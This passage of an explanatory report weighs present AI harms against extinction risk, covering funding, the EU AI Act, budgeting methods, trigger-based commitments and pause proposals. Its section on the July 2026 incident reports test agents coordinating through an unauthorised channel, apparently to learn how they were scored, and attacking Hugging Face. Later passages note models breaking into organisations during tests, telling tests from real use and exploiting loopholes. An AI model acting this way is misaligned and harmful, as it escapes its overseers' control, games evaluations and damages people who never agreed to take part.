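| Present AI harms | $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year | Covers one coalition, whose interests include the arts and education |
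| Health aid | About $43 billion in 2025, $41 billion in 2026 | Reconstructed from a superseded estimate |

On these figures, philanthropists will spend about 18 times as much on extreme AI risk in 2026 as Humanity AI has pledged per year. That supports critics who think private donors neglect present harms, but the ratio is unreliable for two reasons. First, more than half of the $1.85 billion is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, plans to allocate to catastrophic risks of all kinds. By mid-October its public lists showed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026, although they omitted at least one grant of $160 million. Second, the ratio leaves out public spending on present harms by courts, data-protection regulators and police fraud units, and no one has worked out how much of their budgets goes on AI.

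The categories also overlap. Manifund lists the OpenAI Foundation as a safety funder, but its programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Another fund on the list pays for work on cybersecurity and the concentration of power. Either funder's work could count as work on present harms.

### Has money moved from one to the other?

One cause can receive more funding than the other without taking money from it. If money had been diverted from present harms, funding for them should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. It has grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American foundations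 pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, and Humanity AI's pledge is more than twice as large.

Pledged money can take a long time to reach grantees. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the coalition's pooled fund had given $8 million to its first grantees by May and set aside another $10 million for a later open call. ChatGPT may also have made donors more generous to every AI-related cause, in which case present-harm groups might have received even more without the talk of extinction. Nobody can rule that out, but there is no sign that these groups have actually lost funding.

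Even if every dollar for AI safety had come out of health budgets, it would explain only a small part of the fall in global health aid. Health aid fell by roughly $6 billion in 2025, about ten times what the listed AI safety funders gave that year. In 2026 Britain and the United States alone cut $1.56 billion. Donor governments made most of these cuts, while the Gates Foundation increased its giving by $249 million.

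Competition is much more plausible inside a foundation that funds both. Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including about $409 million through the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety. Some of that money could have bought malaria nets. But its AI work now also helps pay for nets. When Coefficient Giving and its main donors' foundation invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they support. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though shares in young companies may turn out to be worth far less. This is one funder's decision, and it could have given the money to malaria work directly.

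People are harder to split between the two sets of risks than money, because an engineer who works full time on superintelligence can't also work full time on preventing fraud. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch careers into AI safety or biosecurity. By November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants of various kinds worth $9.15 million. There seem to be no figures on what the people who switch were doing before. If most of them leave advertising or finance, work on present harms loses little, but it would suffer if they were public-health researchers or experts on biased algorithms. Surveying grant recipients would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

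### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers both kinds of risk. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, where a faulty system can wrong somebody today. It also has rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the systemic risks.

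The history of the EU's AI Act is evidence against the idea that concern about extinction displaces work on nearer-term harms. The European Commission's 2021 draft listed high-risk uses but had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules after ChatGPT appeared, when the debate about extinction was most prominent. They kept the duties for high-risk uses and also required some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

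Amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 seem at first to support the critics. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
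| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Job applicants rejected by a faulty program must wait 16 months longer for these protections, while the rules on the most powerful models remain in force. But fear of existential risk doesn't appear to have caused the delay. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed were late, and it wanted to lower the cost of complying. Business leaders who had asked for a two-year pause earlier that year wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well, but the duties for those models had already begun by the time the Commission acted. The same amendments added the two bans, both on present harms, which suggests that concern about the distant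 future had not pushed such harms aside.

Critics have a better case in the UK. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extreme risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided the others do their part. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The committee did accept that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

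The same article argues that neither side of this debate pays enough attention to poorer countries, citing misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. Even if a European or American law covers both kinds of risk, it is weak evidence about these countries, where officials may have no staff to deal with either.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the testing of very powerful models. Narayanan sees it as a case of people worried about ethics and people worried about safety helping each other, despite being mostly unwilling to work together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and both groups lost what they had gained.

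### Labels that hide the overlap

All of this assumes that AI risks fall into two sets. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the usual labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI has to be, when its effects will be felt, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. People who say "long-term" often mean advanced AI, distant effects, speculative reasoning and enormous stakes all at once, but these don't have to go together.

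| Case | AI required | Timing | Certainty | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lender's software rejects qualified applicants | Existing | Now | Well documented | Serious for each victim |
| AI gradually weakens elections and public trust | Existing or a little better | Now and for decades | Disputed | Possibly extreme |
| Superintelligence takes over in 2028 | Far beyond today's | Within a few years | Speculative | Extreme |

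An AI takeover in 2028 would be "long-term" only in the sense that it is speculative and requires better AI than exists today. The gradual loss of public trust is both a near-term and a long-term risk, and it doesn't fit clearly within either camp's concerns.

*Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, discusses cases like that one and distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, none of which would threaten humanity by itself. AI might spread false information, make surveillance cheap, put people out of work and leave computer networks easier to attack. These problems can worsen one another, because people who trust nothing they read are harder to organise in a crisis, and a government short of tax revenue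 repairs its networks more slowly. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a large attack on power grids, causes an irreversible collapse.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, by helping false information about vaccines spread faster, AI could make an engineered pandemic more dangerous even if it had no part in creating the virus.

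If these arguments are right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and the two sets of risks compete less than supposed. But nobody has measured the size of the effect. The 2022 paper describes itself as a first step and calls for others to estimate the likelihoods. The claim that the damage would be permanent is the hardest to defend. Societies have recovered after losing cities, governments and most of their trade, and slow damage gives people time to notice it and respond, which a sudden takeover might not.

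Even if existential risk is accumulative, some present harms matter more to humanity's survival than others. Insecure power grids matter much more than biased exam-marking software, however unfair the software is to students. Anyone who wants to prioritize the students still needs the moral argument that an institution is wronging them. A person who accepts Kasirzadeh's account could also be very worried about existential risk while thinking superintelligence is a century away.

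### When a test of dangerous AI caused real damage

Present harms and loss of control became harder to separate in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities that should have been isolated. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Christiano fears the same behaviour on a larger scale. But the attack didn't require superintelligence, and it had an identifiable victim that had not agreed to take part.

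The attack meets the usual tests for a present harm under Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions, because it used existing AI, had immediate effects, is well documented and did limited damage. It also shows, on a small scale, how research on future dangers can hurt people now, since developers run tests like this one partly to find out whether a model is dangerous. The attack is also a documented case of loss of control, which some people were waiting for before they worked on that risk.

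The attack gives researchers a real case for studying how the agents escaped, how they coordinated and why OpenAI took days to notice, although it doesn't show whether a larger attack could end in a takeover. Hugging Face's security staff and people who fear extinction both have reason to want this research. It won't help a rejected loan applicant or a child with malaria, so a government or foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose how much to spend on it and how much on helping people like them.

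## How to divide effort when the forecasts disagree

A foundation might have 100 units of money to divide between the danger of superintelligence and everything else it cares about, from voice-clone fraud to malaria. Its advisers disagree about when superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and the foundation has to decide before they agree. The usual method, expected value, requires it to settle on one probability. Two other methods, minimax regret and robust decision-making, don't, but each requires some other judgement instead.

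### Settling on one probability

Suppose the benefit from each cause grows with the square root of spending, so doubling the money adds about 41% to the benefit. Success against superintelligence risk is worth ten times as much as success elsewhere, but only if the danger is real and arrives when the money can still help. If the foundation's credence in that is *p*, and it spends *s* units on superintelligence, then:

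**expected benefit = 10p√s + √(100 − s)**

At the best split, the last unit spent on each side adds the same amount. For superintelligence that amount is 10p ÷ (2√s), and for everything else it is 1 ÷ (2√(100 − s)). Setting these equal and rearranging gives:

**s ÷ (100 − s) = (10p)²**

At a credence of 3%, the right-hand side is 0.3², or 0.09, so *s* is about 8. The table gives the share for other credences and for two changes to the assumptions.

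| Credence | Superintelligence share | Share if success is worth 100 times as much | Share if each doubling of spending adds the same benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% | 0.1 | 13 | 4 |
| 3% | 8 | 90 | 23 |
| 10% | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 20% | 80 | over 99 | 67 |
| 30% | 90 | over 99 | 75 |

Informed people's estimates span most of this range, from 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts to 20% for the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group. A foundation that switched from the superforecasters' estimate to the concerned group's would raise its superintelligence budget from almost nothing to four fifths of the total.

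The swing is so large because the formula squares the credence. In the last column, which assumes that returns diminish faster, the same change of advisers moves the share from 4% to 67%. If returns didn't diminish at all, the foundation should spend everything on one side and switch sides at a credence of 10%.

The value of success matters as much as the credence because the formula uses only their product. The calculation is useful for finding out which assumption an argument about budgets depends on, but it would be a mistake to set a budget from its "8" or "90", since nobody has measured either the value or the credence.

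### Choosing the smallest regret

Someone who doesn't trust any of these credences can use *minimax regret*. They list the possible outcomes and work out each choice's *regret* in each outcome, which is the gap between the benefit it produces and the most that any choice could have produced. They then pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

If the danger in the example is real, the benefit is 10√s + √(100 − s), which can reach 100.5. If it isn't, the money spent on superintelligence achieves nothing, and the foundation can get at most 10, by spending everything elsewhere.

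| Superintelligence share | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it is not | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 62.6 | 0.4 | 62.6 |
| 50 | 22.7 | 2.9 | 22.7 |
| 82 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The answer is about 82, which an expected-value planner would choose at a credence of 21%. So a sceptic who adopts minimax regret to avoid made-up probabilities spends like someone very worried. The method gives the same answer whether the danger has an even chance or one chance in a billion, which brings back the problem of fanaticism even though no one has defended fanaticism.

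The method is also sensitive to which outcomes are included. Suppose an adviser adds a severe pandemic, in which superintelligence isn't a danger but the money spent elsewhere becomes ten times as valuable. The best share for superintelligence falls from 82 to about 45, even though nothing else has changed. People who use this method therefore have to argue about which outcomes are plausible enough to include, which is in effect an argument about probability.

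### Doing tolerably well under every plausible forecast

Planners can use *robust decision-making* when they expect the disagreement to last. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it for problems such as water supply, where planners can't agree on the future climate. A planner tests each option against many possible futures, looks for those in which it fails badly, and prefers an option that does tolerably well in all the futures, even if it is the best in none.

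For the foundation, that means comparing each split with the best one at every credence its advisers think plausible.

| Superintelligence share | Share of the best result at 3% | At 10% | At 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 57% |
| 50 | 88% | 100% | 89% |
| 90 | 58% | 89% | 100% |

The ideal share ranges from 8 to 90, but an even split is never more than 12% below the best result. If the foundation will accept anything within 15% of the best result, any share from about 41 to 56 is acceptable. Extending the range of credences down to the superforecasters' 0.38% makes little difference, since a share of 36 still achieves at least 82% of the best result at every credence up to 30%.

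An even split does well because the first money spent on any cause does the most good. Without diminishing returns, it would achieve only about two thirds of the best result at 3% or at 30%. The case for a mixed budget therefore depends on both causes having good unfunded projects, which a foundation can check more easily than a probability of extinction.

Measuring results as a percentage of the best result is also a choice. An 18% shortfall is 1.8 units of benefit at a credence of 0.38% and 5.6 units at 30%, so someone who measured in units would put more effort into superintelligence.

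### When it is safe to wait

The foundation could also hold back some money until it has seen the evidence from 2027. Waiting makes sense only if the warning will come early enough to leave time to respond.

Suppose a safeguard, such as data centres that a hostile state can't break into, takes four years to build and costs 1 unit of money a year. It would prevent a loss worth 100 units, and a leading indicator will give one year's warning of the danger. A foundation that waits for the warning will finish three years too late. Building the whole safeguard without waiting would cost 4 units, which is worthwhile if the chance of the danger is above 4%.

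There is often a cheaper plan. The foundation might spend 1 unit now on the slowest parts, such as designs, permits and trained staff, so that the remaining work takes a year and costs 3 units. It would then start that work only if the warning came. With a 10% chance of danger:

| Plan | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
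| Build everything now | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Prepare now, finish on warning | 10 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Same, if the indicator misses half of all dangers | 5 | 1.15 | 3.85 |

Preparing is better than building everything unless the warning often fails. For AI, warnings are getting harder to rely on. METR published new capability tests of public models on 20 November 2026, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

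Governments respond slowly even to warnings they believe. The European Commission drafted its AI Act in 2021, and the duties for high-risk uses begin in December 2027, more than six years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He contrasts this slowness with AI's progress over four years, from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

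Encryption is another area where responding could take much longer than the warning allows. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major security standards. If an algorithm broke such a standard, attackers could start using it the same day, but banks and governments would need years to replace the standard.

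AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think progress before 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they recommend no particular policy.

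The dilemma is hardest to resolve for measures that are slow to build and hard to undo, such as a new agency with its own budget and staff, which will probably last longer than the reasons for creating it. A reporting rule that turns out badly can lapse after two years. So a government can reasonably require less evidence for an early measure if it has an end date, or if officials can finish most of the slow preparation without imposing anything on anyone.

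### Which work to do now

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked what kind of work people should do first when a risk is still some way off. He argued that work aimed directly at the danger is usually better left until late, because it is hard to see far ahead what will be needed. Someone who tried to make AI safe in 1990 would have studied systems that nobody uses now. Training people, building up a field and setting a technology's course are better done early, because their effects accumulate and a small change of direction at the start saves a large correction later.

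This is good advice for someone who knows roughly how far away the danger is. But forecasts range from 2027 to 2060, so the same project could be far too late or much too early. A doctorate in AI safety would make sense if superintelligence came in 2045, but it would be nearly useless if superintelligence came in 2028, because then only direct work on current models would matter.

Some people who expect a long wait nonetheless work as if the time were short. They argue that effort should go where it changes most, and that it changes most on short timelines, because few people are ready and no later wave of money or talent will come to help. Suppose the foundation gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival 80%. If a unit of work aimed at early arrival would cut the risk there by 0.5 percentage points, and a unit aimed at late arrival would cut the risk there by only 0.1 points, then:

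**early: 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 points**

**late: 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 points**

By this calculation, the early work is worth more, even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely. But the 0.5 is a guess, and one could just as easily argue that work does less good on a short timeline, because most research won't finish, companies have already chosen their methods, and it may be too late to prevent some dangers. If those problems lower the 0.5 to 0.2, the early work is worth 0.04 points, half as much as the late work. The 0.1 for training could also be too low, since the people trained go on to train others.

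Someone who acts for years as if superintelligence will arrive in 2028 may also start to believe it, and use up savings, health and credibility that they would badly need in 2035. A group can limit this risk by writing down, next to its plan, the probability it actually assigns to an early arrival. It can also have some members prepare for an early arrival and others for a late one, so that nobody has to plan for both.

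### Commitments that depend on a trigger

A company or government can avoid deciding too early by promising now to act if a stated event occurs. Researchers call this an *if-then commitment*. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an ambitious version. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a test found one, the model's developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after someone had studied the ability and put safeguards in place.

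A conditional commitment is attractive because people with very different timelines can all sign it. Someone who thinks the trigger won't occur before 2050 expects to give up nothing for decades, and someone who expects it next year gets a commitment that would otherwise be politically impossible.

An agreement to slow down after a specified event works only if someone notices the event and the signatories then do what they said. Both are doubtful when the company that would have to slow down also measures whether it should. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best-documented example.

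Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress, and planned to have strong security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97.

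The difference could arise without anyone lying, because a figure of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is consistent with "less than 2", "about 2" and "possibly above 2", and the company chose which of these to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the recent changes to its policy. The company may have had good reasons for the update, but readers have to place a good deal of trust in a company that can revise a threshold in the same document where it judges whether it has crossed it.

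METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision was based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its newest released model that this model probably didn't meet the threshold.

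As Zinner points out, these statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. To its credit, Anthropic declared the line crossed based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. But when Rodriguez described the announcement, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications. It had planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers by this point, and such security takes a long time to build. A trigger set for when the safeguard should be finished leaves no time to build it, so the safeguard also needs an earlier trigger for starting the work.

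Outside review helps, provided the company doesn't control it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but an unwelcome review might never have appeared. METR expects different terms in future. It would be better for one organisation to take the measurements and another to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, with a written list of actions that must then follow within a fixed number of days.

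### Measures to buy under any forecast

For any proposal, we can ask what we would lose by adopting it if short timelines prove wrong and what it would achieve if they prove right.

| Measure | If short timelines prove wrong | If they prove right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork and embarrassment for companies, but customers still learn about dangerous products | Governments hear about near misses sooner, but a report stops nothing by itself |
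| Independent evaluators | Salaries and some risk of leaked secrets, but safety claims still get checked | Someone outside the company can say when it has crossed a line |
| Cyber defence | Mostly repaid by fewer thefts and ransom attacks | Models are harder to steal, though a superintelligence might still break in |
| Pandemic preparedness | Repaid in the next natural pandemic | Helps if the danger involves a virus, and otherwise does little |
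| Pause or long slowdown | Later medicines and growth, and perhaps a lost lead over China | Time for safety research that nobody can get any other way |

The events of 2026 make a good case for incident reporting. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six episodes between July and September. In one, Google reported in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May. In another, Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. The victims deserved to know sooner, even if superintelligence is a century away. A rule with a deadline would require companies to pay for such reviews, but they cost little compared with training a model.

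Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, and Anthropic has begun to admit them. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would be free to publish, within limits for confidentiality and security. How much they add depends on those limits, since METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic was redacted.

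Cyber defence probably has the best return of the five. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that Amodei thinks this number is typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. If a safety-minded company with ample money had that many, a hospital is unlikely to have fewer in proportion to its size.

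Preparing for pandemics is the only measure on the list that doesn't depend on AI at all. Stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would have saved many lives in 2020. They may matter more now, because several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with such weapons. It would presumably plan around these preparations, so they are much better protection against a person using a chatbot.

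People don't have to agree about superintelligence to support the first four measures. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made this argument in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein had in mind judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons. Stix and Maas proposed that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about distant ones should cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate views.

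Agreeing on a policy without discussing the reasons for it is appealing, and most laws probably get passed that way, but it can fail when someone has to fill in the details. A consumer advocate wants an incident form to record scams and unfair refusals, while someone who fears an AI takeover wants it to record every attempt by an AI to leave its test environment. The agreement holds if the form has room for both, but if the agency can investigate only one kind of report, the two sides need to discuss their reasons.

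### Pausing and pacing

A pause is the hardest proposal for people to support together when they disagree about the reasons for it, because it would sacrifice so much if the danger isn't real. Current proposals range from a two-week wait to a halt lasting years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he now favors slowing AI development. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks slowing down for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to study and secure their models. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits,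 and governments to seek agreement with China.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Instead, he wants a law that would bar companies from using a much more capable new model for AI research for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

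In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much later the milestones would arrive under each measure. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
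| 14 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

The delays are short because the company keeps working with its previous model while it waits, and loses only the new model's extra help. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. But if each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as the one before, two weeks with the old model accomplish what the new one would in 10.8 days, so each wait delays progress by about 3 days, and all six by about 19. That total is close to Lifland's range. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds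 the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

The law Amodei proposes would impose a wait of a few months, though he has said that a year or two would make the difference. He would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and the first version of the law may be worth having mainly because it creates the rule and the inspectors. The six-week training delay looks better if judged by what Anthropic's staff did with it. The company says the delay helped move people into security work, and more than 100 additional employees are now moving to safety projects.

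The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Its members want AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei disagrees with them about whether to pause at all and, as Lifland reads him, about whether the risk can become very small without an international agreement. Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by only 6 to 12 months, so the United States could not slow down alone for many years without giving up the lead.

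Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing isn't safe either. A country that races may lose, frighten its rival into a war, or build something that neither side controls. They see little sign so far that China is determined to reach superintelligence first, so an American sprint could prompt China to race. They also concede that AI is much harder to count than missiles. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

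About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a needless one-year pause would lead to 6 million more deaths. To save more people than that among the 8.2 billion now alive, a pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 3% should find it easy to believe that a well-used year would do this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would need the pause to remove most of the danger.

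The calculation changes if the pause doesn't end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on heavy investment that wouldn't return once it stopped, so a pause would probably become an AI winter. On the same assumptions, a thirty-year delay would lose 180 million lives. To offset that loss, the pause would have to cut extinction risk by about 2.2 percentage points, most of the experts' 3%. Investors came back after earlier AI winters, but it took years. A planner who is unsure about the danger should therefore prefer a slowdown with a fixed end, or one that lifts when companies meet a stated safety standard.

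A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its competitors. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. This is a good argument for a law, but it also serves the interests of a company that would rather not slow down first.

The cheapest proposal came before any of these. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, such as ways to check whether another country is keeping its promises, but they didn't ask for a pause itself. If superintelligence is decades away, governments will have paid for some verification research that they could also use in other treaties. If it comes in 2030, having the tools ready might let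 governments do in one year what would otherwise be a four-year scramble. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the request came late, and governments would have to attempt a slowdown with the verification methods they already have.
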